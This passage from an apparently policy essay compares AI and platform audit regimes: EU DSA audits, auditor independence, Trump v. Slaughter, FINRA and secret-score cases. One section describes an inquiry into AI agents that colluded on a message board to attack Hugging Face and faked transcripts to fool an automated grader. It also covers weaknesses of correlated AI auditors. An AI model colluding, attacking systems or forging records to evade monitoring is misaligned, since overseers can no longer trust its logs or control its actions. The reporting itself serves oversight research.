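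In the first round, KPMG found that Wikipedia was the only platform without a negative finding, which matches Compact's figure of 18 out of 19. KPMG's chart of overall opinions, however, shows 16 platforms (84 per cent) with a negative opinion, probably because KPMG classified some reports differently. In the second round, 19 of the 23 platforms received a negative overall opinion. Only Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive report.

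The public learns very little from an overall audit opinion when nearly every platform fails, because a platform that sends some notices late gets the same grade as one that ignores its duties to children. The results for single obligations are more useful. In the second round, 43 per cent of platforms failed the duty to tell people promptly what had happened to their reports of illegal content and how they could challenge the decision, up from 15 per cent a year earlier.

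The fall in negative findings from 11 to 6 per cent may exaggerate the improvement. The three percentages KPMG reports add up to 100, so they seem to leave out obligations on which the auditor gave no opinion. On some platforms, those made up as much as a fifth of the total. If an auditor stops giving an opinion on an obligation that the platform failed the year before, the share of negative findings falls even though the platform has changed nothing.

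### Who decides what "timely" means

The DSA contains many words, such as "timely", "frequently" and "user-friendly", that an auditor has to define before testing compliance. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel expected auditors to explain how they understood each one. But in the accounting firm EY's audit of Facebook, he found that the "audit criteria" repeated the text of the law, sometimes with management's definition added. EY and Meta, Facebook's owner, had agreed in their contract that EY would give no opinions on how to interpret the law.

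The Act requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a "timely" way, which Facebook took to mean within 72 hours. It also requires them to suspend people who "frequently" post plainly illegal content. Facebook set the threshold at seven violations in a year, after which it would block the person for 24 hours. Holznagel calls that benchmark surprisingly friendly to offenders, but he credits the audits with making it public, since nobody outside the company could have objected to it otherwise.

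An auditor who accepts such definitions can miss a breach. Large platforms must let users choose recommendations that do not rely on profiling. Campaign groups complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this setting after a user chose it. EY's audits did not mention this as a problem, presumably because EY had never decided how long the choice should last.

Accountants have a reasonable defence for refusing to interpret the law. If every auditor interpreted it for itself, two platforms could do the same thing and get different results, and only a court can say with authority what the law means. Holznagel accepts that auditors' opinions would differ but considers this an advantage, since the Commission, the courts and the public could compare the interpretations. His view seems stronger here, because an auditor who refuses to interpret the law uses the platform's interpretation instead.

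Holznagel also criticizes how the audits dealt with algorithms. Lawmakers expected auditors to be able to examine recommendation systems, and the Act gives them a right to the necessary data. Yet EY's report on YouTube expressly gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of algorithmic systems, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements. EY did inspect YouTube's code and documents to check that the company had described its recommendation system correctly, but Holznagel found no sign that EY had formed its own view of the risks the system creates.

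### Three rules, four platforms

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors checked the same rules on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round of audits. KPMG audited TikTok, and EY audited the other three.

| Rule | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change, but did not report the size of the effect | Checked that the option existed and was easy to find | Could not confirm that the option had worked throughout the year |
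| No advertising to minors based on profiling | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in telling minors from adults, without figures | Accepted the age that users gave | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors, because of an official investigation |
| No advertising targeted by sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Relied on contracts that made others responsible for the data | Tested a filter that blocks forbidden keywords |

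These methods can miss violations of the third rule. An advertiser that cannot select "people with diabetes" might reach much the same audience by selecting people who read about blood sugar. Checking the menu or the keyword filter would not reveal this.

EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram were almost identical, although people use the two services differently. Solarova and colleagues also noticed that KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted the limits of its evidence, while EY gave YouTube positive conclusions on claims for which EY provided no figures. If this pattern is general, companies benefit when their auditors are vague. But the comparison covers only three rules and four reports, and the confidential versions may contain evidence that the public ones leave out.

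Auditors also rely heavily on what platforms tell them, which can be wrong. In research that Solarova and colleagues cite, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. Solarova and colleagues recommend a form of behavioural testing in which auditors create simulated users and record what the platform shows them. With simulated users, an auditor could have tested the first rule in the table by changing the setting every week and checking whether it still worked.

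### X replaces its auditor

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting. Albert reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that FTI was the only auditor in that round to give a negative opinion on how a platform assessed and reduced its risks to society.

FTI found that X had not properly examined how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X said it had assessed the risks from data separately, but could not produce the assessment. X also has a policy of leaving some offensive posts up but showing them to fewer people. It counted this only as a safeguard, whereas FTI expected it to consider whether leaving the posts up was itself a risk.

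The Commission was already investigating X over the same duties. Other auditors would have withheld their opinions. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO had advised its members that they should often withhold an opinion during an official investigation, because the Commission might hold important evidence that the auditor has not seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear being sued or disciplined if the Commission later disagrees with them. EY gave no opinion on 14 of Facebook's obligations because of official investigations, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's for the same reason.

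Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that permits this. The Commission might always learn something that an auditor does not know, but the auditor can still report what it found and say what it did not see, as FTI did. The practice also removes the independent check from the duties regulators have the most reason to worry about. Albert points out that investigations and appeals can take years, during which the public may see no audit opinion on those duties.

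X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the law was unclear and that the Commission might reach a different conclusion. For the second round it hired BDO, which followed the industry group's advice and gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. According to KPMG, X then had no negative findings on individual obligations. BDO still gave it a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations, while the auditor of Facebook and Instagram faced the same problem and gave no overall opinion.

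Of the 19 platforms that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. X moved to a firm that it could expect to stay silent on the most awkward questions. The change does not prove that X wanted an easier auditor, and some EU laws require companies to change auditors from time to time to keep the relationship from becoming too comfortable. But the other auditors have now seen that the only firm to give a client a failing verdict on these duties lost that client.

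### What the audits have changed

The best evidence in favour of the European audits comes from people who work on them. Compact, which KPMG publishes in the Netherlands, reports that platforms have hired compliance officers, that boards take the subject more seriously, and that some companies have delayed new features to consider the risks. These are effects we would want from an audit, but most of them could equally come from the Act's other duties and the threat of fines. The second round of audits also found no negative results on the rules for recommendation systems, compared with 13 to 25 per cent on various parts of those rules a year earlier.

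The Commission has acted mainly on its own investigations. By KPMG's count, it had sent platforms 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations by the second round. Three had ended, two with binding promises and one with a €120 million fine, imposed on X in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules. The investigation into X's management of risks, the subject of FTI's harshest findings, was still open. Albert notes that the Commission had not formally said whether auditors may withhold opinions during an investigation, which in practice allowed them to keep doing so.

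The European Commission has begun to supply some of the missing criteria. In July 2025 it issued guidelines on protecting minors. KPMG expects these to become the main benchmark for that duty in the third round of audits, due for publication in late November 2026. Auditors who follow them will have a firmer standard than a platform's own definition of "reasonable certainty" about a user's age.

### Where the two laws went wrong

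New York City's auditors calculate a precise impact ratio, but the law sets no minimum, so even the worst possible ratio satisfies it once the employer publishes the result. Auditors under the DSA must decide whether a platform passed, often without a measurement. If the city set a minimum ratio, or the EU defined "timely" in hours, auditors could reach conclusions that their clients had not effectively determined in advance.

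The laws differ more on scope. When KPMG compiled its second study in December 2025, the online marketplace Temu had not published an audit report. Anyone could notice that the report was missing, because the Commission had designated Temu and its name was on a public list. In New York, nobody can tell whether an employer that has posted no audit was required to post one. A register of employers that use hiring software, whether or not they think the law covers them, would make a missing audit easier to interpret. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central collection of audits in a standard format, with old reports preserved. The EU's list does not prevent a platform's auditor from leaving out the hardest questions.

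Both laws also depended on somebody acting on the results. New York relied on job seekers to avoid biased employers and to complain, although few of them are in a position to turn down an interview because of an impact ratio. The EU relied on platforms to follow their auditors' advice and on the Commission to step in when they refused. X refused, and a year later the public had less information than before about how the company managed risks.

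A frontier developer cannot avoid the Illinois audit law by describing its model as one factor among several, but the developer will still write the safety framework that its auditor checks.

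## Can regulators and auditors be kept independent, and who holds them to account?

Under the Illinois law, developers will choose and pay their own auditors, as employers in New York and large platforms in the EU already do. After a damning audit, X was free to hire a more cautious firm. An auditor hired this way knows that it may lose next year's fee if its report is harsh. Economists working in western India have tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor.

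### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in the state of Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends its report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The rules for auditors looked strict. They had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

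A proper audit of a typical factory cost around 40,000 rupees, but factories reported paying about 24,000 on average. From this gap, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) inferred in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors were often skipping measurements and making up the results.

With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on all 473 factories they had identified as subject to the rule in two industrial regions. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the others, they picked the auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest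 to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it, where a reading was less likely to attract attention. Under the new system, that share fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the result held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems, which means the same auditors reported more truthfully about factories that could not choose or dismiss them.

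About six months after the last audit visits, factories under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed, although other evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. They argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor who is assigned at random but paid too little will still skip the measurements. A higher fee without repeat visits leaves room for bribes, and if repeat visits are the only change, the next client will still prefer a lenient auditor.

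### How far the result applies to AI

The experiment applies most directly to software like the fraud score, where the audit produces a number that someone else can check. A regulator could assign auditors to vendors, pay them from a fund, and have a second team rerun one test in five on the same closed files. If an auditor reported 60 wrongly stopped payments and the second team counted 240, the auditor would have to explain the difference.

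Frontier AI is a harder case. The Gujarat study had 42 audit firms in its first year, whereas Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating the safety of frontier models. If three organisations are qualified to audit four developers, random assignment cannot stop auditors and developers from getting to know each other. Paying auditors for accuracy is also risky when the finding is a judgement. Two careful reviewers of a risk report may honestly disagree, and an auditor who earned a bonus for agreeing with the second reviewer would learn to write what most reviewers would write.

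Pollution fell in Gujarat because the regulator could punish factories for violations found in honest audits. The same reform in New York City would produce more reliable impact ratios, but an employer with a very poor ratio could still publish it and keep using the hiring tool. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

Gujarat's old system is perhaps the more useful warning for American lawmakers. It certified auditors, limited how long they could keep a client, and could take away their certificates, yet 29 per cent of audits still produced false reports. California's two new laws on AI auditors rely mostly on similar safeguards.

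### What changed after Enron

The best-known case of an auditor that depended on its client is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron and was afraid of losing them. According to *Outsider Oversight*, this dependence is widely thought to have contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies.

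Congress let companies continue to hire and pay their own auditors. There is some evidence that an overseer helps anyway. One study found that auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect did better work than those it could not, most of whom audited foreign companies. But the two groups differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would provide.

Findings from other industries are mostly consistent with those from Gujarat. Car owners who can choose their inspector choose lenient ones, and emissions-testing stations with more to sell to their customers pass more cars that should fail. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, inspectors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. However, the evidence for making companies change auditors is mixed, because an auditor needs time to learn how a client works. If a large platform replaced an auditor who had just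 worked out how it stores its advertising data, the new auditor would have to learn this again.

*Outsider Oversight* therefore recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose AI auditors, or that a central fund pay them. It also calls for an audit oversight board, which could discipline auditors, stop them selling other services to the companies they audit, and decide whether to make them rotate.

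Brundage and colleagues want a similar board for frontier AI. It would be a non-profit whose standards the government would approve, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It might repeat some audits with the same access as the original auditor, much as the engineers did in Gujarat. To protect the board from capture, they would give it several sources of funding and many members from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

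Some of the usual rules for auditors are hard to apply to frontier AI. In other fields, people question an auditor's independence when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. A firm that audits only frontier developers could hardly stay below that, because there are so few of them. Many of the experts also own shares in these companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other specialists take part if they disclosed theirs. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts, so that a developer cannot shop around for an auditor who accepts worse terms.

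Brundage and colleagues are less certain about who should pay auditors. The money could come from insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry, and they hoped to see progress towards one of these by the end of 2026. There has been little progress in American law, where Illinois and California both let auditors take fees from the companies they assess.

A levy seems the best of these options. One estimate puts the cost of a moderate-assurance audit at $1 million or more, about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered by the Illinois audit duty, so cost is a weak objection. Insurers would want accurate information about losses they might have to cover, but would care less about harm for which nobody can sue. With a levy, the regulator would presumably choose the auditors and they would have a reason to please it, which is an improvement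 only if the regulator wants to hear bad news.

### Money, staff, tools and evidence

An auditor who takes no money from a company can still depend on it. METR and Redwood Research accepted no fee for their inquiry into how OpenAI's models came to attack Hugging Face. But the records were far too long for three people to read in six days. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and some 1.2 million entries from a message board the models had used to plan the attack. So the investigators analysed them with OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI.

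The choice of model was awkward because GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that Sol accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved, and an unreleased research model for nearly all the rest. The investigators found that Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. They did not catch it lying, but could not rule out that it had misled them. They also thought that reading about agents that had colluded might have made Sol more likely to collude.

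OpenAI supplied the evidence too. It first selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, and later added 1,196 that it found with a simple search for use of the message board. To check that this set was complete, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, the set recorded only a little over 90 per cent of what agents did there. Other auditors could use the same test, which takes little work, to check an auditee's selection of records.

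The investigators could not so easily check whether the transcripts were accurate. To fool an automated grader, the agents had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained fakes of this kind. The fakes the investigators noticed were all small, obvious tests, but better ones would have been harder to notice.

The most serious limit on the investigators was probably the scope they had agreed to. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, although it had said publicly that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and that the break-in to its own systems continued after 13 July. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation.

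*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, September 2026) presents a protocol for grading this kind of dependence. It grades an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and how hard it would be to falsify the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. The table gives the scales for control and evidence.

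| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the evidence can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The auditee reviews itself | Nothing; it is the AI agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tampering by the agent, but not by the company that runs it |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee pays | Later tampering, because an outsider has witnessed the record |
| 3 | An organisation that somebody else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | Fabrication from the start, because secure hardware produced the record |

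The audits required in Illinois and under the Digital Services Act would probably get a 2 for control. The transcripts in the Hugging Face inquiry were company logs, which would normally get a 1 for evidence, but the ones the agents had faked would deserve a lower score.

Shared technology matters because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI agent and the AI system that audits it each miss a fraction *p* of faults, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss a fault is:

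P(both miss) = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If an auditor and another reviewer each miss 20 per cent of faults, and their misses are unrelated, only 4 per cent of faults get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12 per cent do. If they always miss the same faults, 20 per cent get past both, and the auditor catches nothing that the other reviewer missed.

Adding more auditors of the same kind does not help much. Ghanem and Al-Bander give another formula, in which *n* equally correlated auditors are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation *ρ* of 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand to slightly less than two. They also cite research in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent judges.

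In one model, a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would reveal only 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle detect. The model's inputs are assumed, including a 60 per cent chance that the internal team reports what it finds, so the figure is an illustration rather than a measurement.

The Hugging Face inquiry would get a 0 for technology wherever it relied on Sol alone, and therefore a 0 overall. That seems too harsh for a report that reconstructed how some 1,200 agents found each other and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. The grade is more useful when applied to each finding separately. The protocol treats a person who repeats a check by hand as independent of the model for that check, so readers could trust the findings that the investigators verified themselves and be more careful with the rest.

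A different model would have been a better tool because it would have been less likely to share Sol's blind spots. Using a rival company's model would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor. The investigators could perhaps have run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on OpenAI's premises, though it might have been less capable.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

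A public regulator avoids some of these problems, because the law can give it its own budget and a right to the evidence. But it may depend on politicians. In the United States, Congress long protected some regulators by allowing the president to remove their heads only for misconduct or neglect. One was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, including against technology companies. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms.

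In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of misconduct. Slaughter sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the commissioners' protection from removal was unconstitutional. It overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection.

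Chief Justice Roberts based the decision on accountability. He reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, and that the FTC uses that power when it writes binding rules, sues companies and decides cases itself. If the president can fire the people who do this work, they remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people". Roberts added that independence from the president often just makes an agency more obedient to Congress.

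In Grant and Keohane's terms, this is the purest form of the delegation model, since power comes from the voters and officials answer for it through the president. Its weakness is that voters judge a president on everything at once, every four years. People who lost their benefits because of a fraud score are unlikely to swing a presidential election, and a president who wants to protect a friendly developer could fire the official investigating it. But the Court's complaint about independent agencies is also fair, because voters have no way to remove a protected commissioner who ignores a harmful system for seven years.

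Justice Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) summarises the dissent as arguing that the Constitution does not mention the removal of officials, and that the decision upsets a practice dating from the first modern independent agency in 1887. The dissenters also asked why the Federal Reserve, the central bank, should be exempt. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court ruled against Trump's attempt to fire a Federal Reserve governor. The Congressional Research Service reads that decision as upholding the governors' protection because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) calls it a narrow ruling that the administration had not let the governor argue her case.

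### What Congress and the states can still do

Congress can create a federal AI regulator with strong powers, but probably cannot stop the president from firing its leaders if their job includes making rules for developers or enforcing the law against them. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has other ways to limit a president's influence. The Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee. The law can require a minimum number of commissioners to be present for a decision, or more than a bare majority to approve it, so that it needs a vote from the other party. The law can also set procedures the agency must follow before making a rule or deciding a case.

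Voting rules make it harder for an agency to act, but do little to make it act. A president who wanted less AI oversight could fire enough commissioners to leave the agency without a quorum. Procedures are probably more useful here. For example, Congress could require the agency's technical staff to publish their test results within 30 days. The president could still fire the head of the agency, but the public could see the results.

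A body that only investigates and reports to Congress has more freedom. The opinion, as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*, allows Congress to create independent agencies to help it with its own work. The Government Accountability Office, which would monitor private AI auditors under the FRONTIER Act, already does such work. The rest of the bill hardly depends on the old protections against dismissal, because the president could already fire the Commerce Department officials who would license auditors and suspend models.

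The decision may also affect how much power Congress is willing to give agencies. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, and the dissenters suggested that Congress might never have given agencies such broad powers without also making them independent. Legislators who distrust the current president or the next one now have a reason to limit an AI regulator's powers.

*Slaughter* concerns the president's powers, so it does not prevent a state from protecting its own regulators, although the state's constitution may. Illinois and California elect their attorneys general separately from their governors, so a governor who is courting an AI company cannot fire the official who enforces the state's AI law. But the California agency that will approve auditors is part of the governor's administration.

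### Private regulators and the case of FINRA

Congress might try to avoid the problem by giving the work to a private body whose leaders the president doesn't appoint. The closest precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private corporation that American stockbroking firms must join. It investigates and prosecutes its members and judges the cases. Its rules have the force of law once the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves them.

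Alpine Securities, a broker that FINRA was trying to expel, challenged this arrangement. It argued that if FINRA is private, Congress has given a company too much public power with too little supervision, and that if FINRA is really part of the government, nobody has properly appointed the officers who hear its cases.

Courts have so far allowed FINRA to keep operating, provided the SEC supervises it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The Supreme Court declined to take the case, and FINRA changed its rules to require that review. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that a district judge has since dismissed Alpine's suit, finding that FINRA is a private body that "is subordinate to the SEC."

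The larger questions remain open. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* reports that in March 2026 another appeals court suggested that a man FINRA had barred for life might have been entitled to a jury trial if he had asked for one in time. Two other brokers filed a broader challenge in Delaware in April. Quinn Emanuel is a law firm with clients in such disputes, so it has some interest in making FINRA look vulnerable, but it also reports FINRA's victories.

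For AI, the lesson seems to be that a private auditor may examine and recommend, but a government official should be able to review any decision that stops a company from doing business. The FRONTIER Act follows this pattern by having the auditor refer a dangerous model to the Secretary of Commerce. The regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark propose would be easier to challenge, because private regulators would write the rules developers must follow.

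Supervision by a federal agency also gives the president some influence over a regulator. The SEC's commissioners, who supervise FINRA, very probably now serve at the president's pleasure. In 2010 the Supreme Court left the PCAOB in place but struck down the double protection that had shielded its members from removal. Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint and remove the members of an AI audit board, to keep any one government from capturing it. In the United States, such a board could probably set voluntary standards, but it would face a serious legal challenge if it tried to enforce American law.

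### Independence in the European Union

European law often requires the independence that the Supreme Court has forbidden. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, an independent authority must oversee compliance with data protection rules. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Germany because its state governments supervised the authorities that enforced these rules on companies. Germany had argued, much as Roberts would later, that officials in a democracy must answer to a government that answers to parliament.

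The Court of Justice replied that there are other ways to keep such an authority democratic. Parliament or the government can appoint its leaders, the legislature can define its powers and require it to report, and the courts can review its decisions. The two courts therefore disagree mainly about whether accountability requires the power to fire a regulator's head at will.

The AI Act demands less independence of regulators than data protection law does. It requires national authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias", but has few rules on who may appoint or dismiss their leaders. The AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, is part of the European Commission. The Commission might be reluctant to impose a large fine on an American developer if it were negotiating a trade agreement with the United States.

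European rules for private auditors also leave the developer or platform with considerable influence. The Digital Services Act prohibits fees that depend on the result and bars auditors from selling the platform related services in the year before or after an audit, but the platform still chooses and pays the auditor. Developers that sign the code of practice for general-purpose models must obtain independent outside evaluations unless they cannot find qualified evaluators. That exception may matter a good deal while there are so few qualified evaluators.

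### Insulation and control

Suppose the regulator in the benefits case is about to report, a month before an election, that the fraud score has stopped payments to 240 honest people. A minister who could fire the head of the regulator might get the report delayed. Protection from dismissal would let the head publish it on time, which is the practical benefit of the insulation Majone defends.

Now suppose the regulator used to work for the vendor, hopes to return, and has not tested the score in five years. The same protection keeps her in her post. Independence from ministers does not make a regulator independent of the industry, and may stop the only people who could correct it from doing so.

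Much of this dilemma disappears if the law lets politicians make some decisions but not others. They have a good claim to decide how many wrongly stopped payments are acceptable and how much money the regulator should have, but no good reason to influence a finding about whether a particular score meets the limit. They could still overrule the consequences of a finding if they had to do so in public and give reasons, as the German minister must when authorising a merger. The law should also allow a protected head to be removed for serious neglect, such as five years without a test, provided that a court could check that the neglect was real.

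### Who checks the regulator

**Courts** can make a regulator obey the law and explain its decisions, but usually only developers sue. A developer can afford to sue when the regulator blocks a product launch, while people harmed by an approved system may not know it exists. A regulator that is sued only when it is strict will learn to be lenient, even if the judges are fair.

**Legislatures** can hold hearings, change the regulator's budget and rewrite the law. But committee members have many other duties and, like the members who did not question the minister's accuracy figure, may not know what to ask. They need somebody to tell them where the regulator's account is weak.

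**Audit offices** can check a regulator's work, as New York's comptroller did by re-examining hiring audits that the city department had already reviewed. An audit office could make such checks routine by borrowing a method from Gujarat. Each year it would repeat a random fifth of the regulator's tests and publish how often the results differed, so the legislature could see whether the regulator was getting better or worse.

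Published reasons help everyone else check the regulator. They should cover decisions not to act, because a captured regulator rarely needs to approve anything scandalous when it can protect a company by not investigating it. When reasons rest on trade secrets or dangerous technical details, the regulator could publish a summary and show the full version to the audit office, which could confirm whether the summary was fair.

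These checks are useful together only if they do not all fail for the same reason. If the regulator, the committee and the court all rely on the vendor's figure for the score's accuracy, the vendor can mislead all three with one false figure. At least one of them has to be able to obtain evidence from another source.

Claimants are one such source, because they know what happened to them. EU data protection law lets people complain to the authority and go to court if it does not deal with the complaint or tell them about its progress within three months. The AI Act also lets anyone complain to the national authority, but gives no matching right to take an inactive authority to court. With such a right, a claimant whose payments stopped at a score of 84 could make the regulator explain to a judge why it had never tested the software.

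## Who answers for harm when the system is secret and proprietary?

A claimant who reaches a court still has to decide whom to sue. Suppose a data company sold address records to the vendor of the fraud score, and one record mixed up her details with those of a convicted fraudster of the same name. The vendor fed the record into its software without checking it, and her score rose to 84.

Each of them can truthfully point to someone else. The data company did not sell its records for detecting fraud. The vendor supplies only a number, and the agency decides how to use it. The agency relied on the vendor's accuracy figure, and the caseworker followed the agency's policy. Bovens's problem of many hands is worse here than inside a single ministry. He describes several ways for a forum to handle it, such as treating the organisation as one person or making its head answer for everyone below.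 Both are quick, but they only work within one organisation, and this mistake passed through three.

Private law can go further. When several parties cause the same damage, courts in many countries let the victim collect the whole sum from any one of them and leave the defendants to argue about their shares. But the claimant usually still has to prove that somebody did something wrong. Busuioc points out that examining a decision like this one means examining both how the software reached its result and what the official did with it. The claimant's lawyer can question the caseworker about what he did with the result, but the vendor treats how the software reached it as a trade secret.

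### *Loomis*: a secret score with a warning attached

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to trying to flee the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included his COMPAS scores, which were high on all three of the tool's scales. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison. The judge cited the scores anyway when he ruled out probation, and he imposed sentences that included six years in prison.

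In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score used in his sentencing because its maker kept its workings secret. His expert witness testified that the judge did not know whether the software had compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. The trial judge had given other reasons for it, including Loomis's record under supervision, and said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Loomis could also check the answers and criminal records that went into the score, but not how the software weighed them.

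ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reports that the Wisconsin Supreme Court lets judges consider such scores only with warnings attached. According to *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* in Today's General Counsel, the warnings must mention that the test is proprietary and that nobody has validated it in Wisconsin. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added in a separate opinion that a judge may "consider" a score but not "rely on" it.

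These conditions probably protect defendants very little. A judge who reads that a score may be unreliable does not learn how unreliable it is, or whether it is too high or too low for the defendant. Only the judge knows how much the score influenced him. The justices themselves had trouble understanding the tool. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that the lawyers at the hearing could not explain how COMPAS worked, and that her colleagues had refused to accept a brief from the company that made it.

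### Houston: teachers who could not check their scores

Less than a year later, a federal court in Texas was less tolerant of secrecy. Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated its teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results improved. A software company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its method secret from both the teachers and the district. The district used the scores to define which teachers were "ineffective" and aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of them. In the 2013–14 school year, a quarter of the teachers rated ineffective left.

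*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a decision of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, describes how little of the scoring anyone could check. The district did not verify teachers' scores or hire anyone to verify them, and it conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher had. Mistakes were also hard to correct, because SAS would have had to rerun the analysis for the whole district, at the district's expense, and other teachers' scores might then have changed.

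The judge held that the teachers had a good claim that this denied them due process, because a public employee facing dismissal must be given reasons detailed enough to show any error. He did not order SAS to reveal its secrets. Ravitch (2017), in *Audrey Amrein Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*, quotes him as saying that "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy". That remedy would let the vendor keep its secret while preventing a public body from using the secret system to dismiss people.

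The judge also rejected the teachers' argument that the scores were too irrational to use. So whether teachers could check the scores mattered more than how good the scores were. This seems right for a court, which is better at judging whether someone had a fair chance to object than at judging statistics. The ruling has limited authority because no higher court reviewed it. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* reports that the district settled the case later that year.

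The two decisions differ mainly in how much the score mattered. In Houston it was the stated reason for dismissing people, whereas in Wisconsin the judge had other reasons. A benefits agency could therefore call the fraud score one factor among several, as New York employers can, and the claimant's lawyer would have to show that caseworkers always follow it.

### *Dun & Bradstreet*: a refused phone contract

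Both American courts treated the secret as something to leave alone. European law has a way to let somebody look at it.

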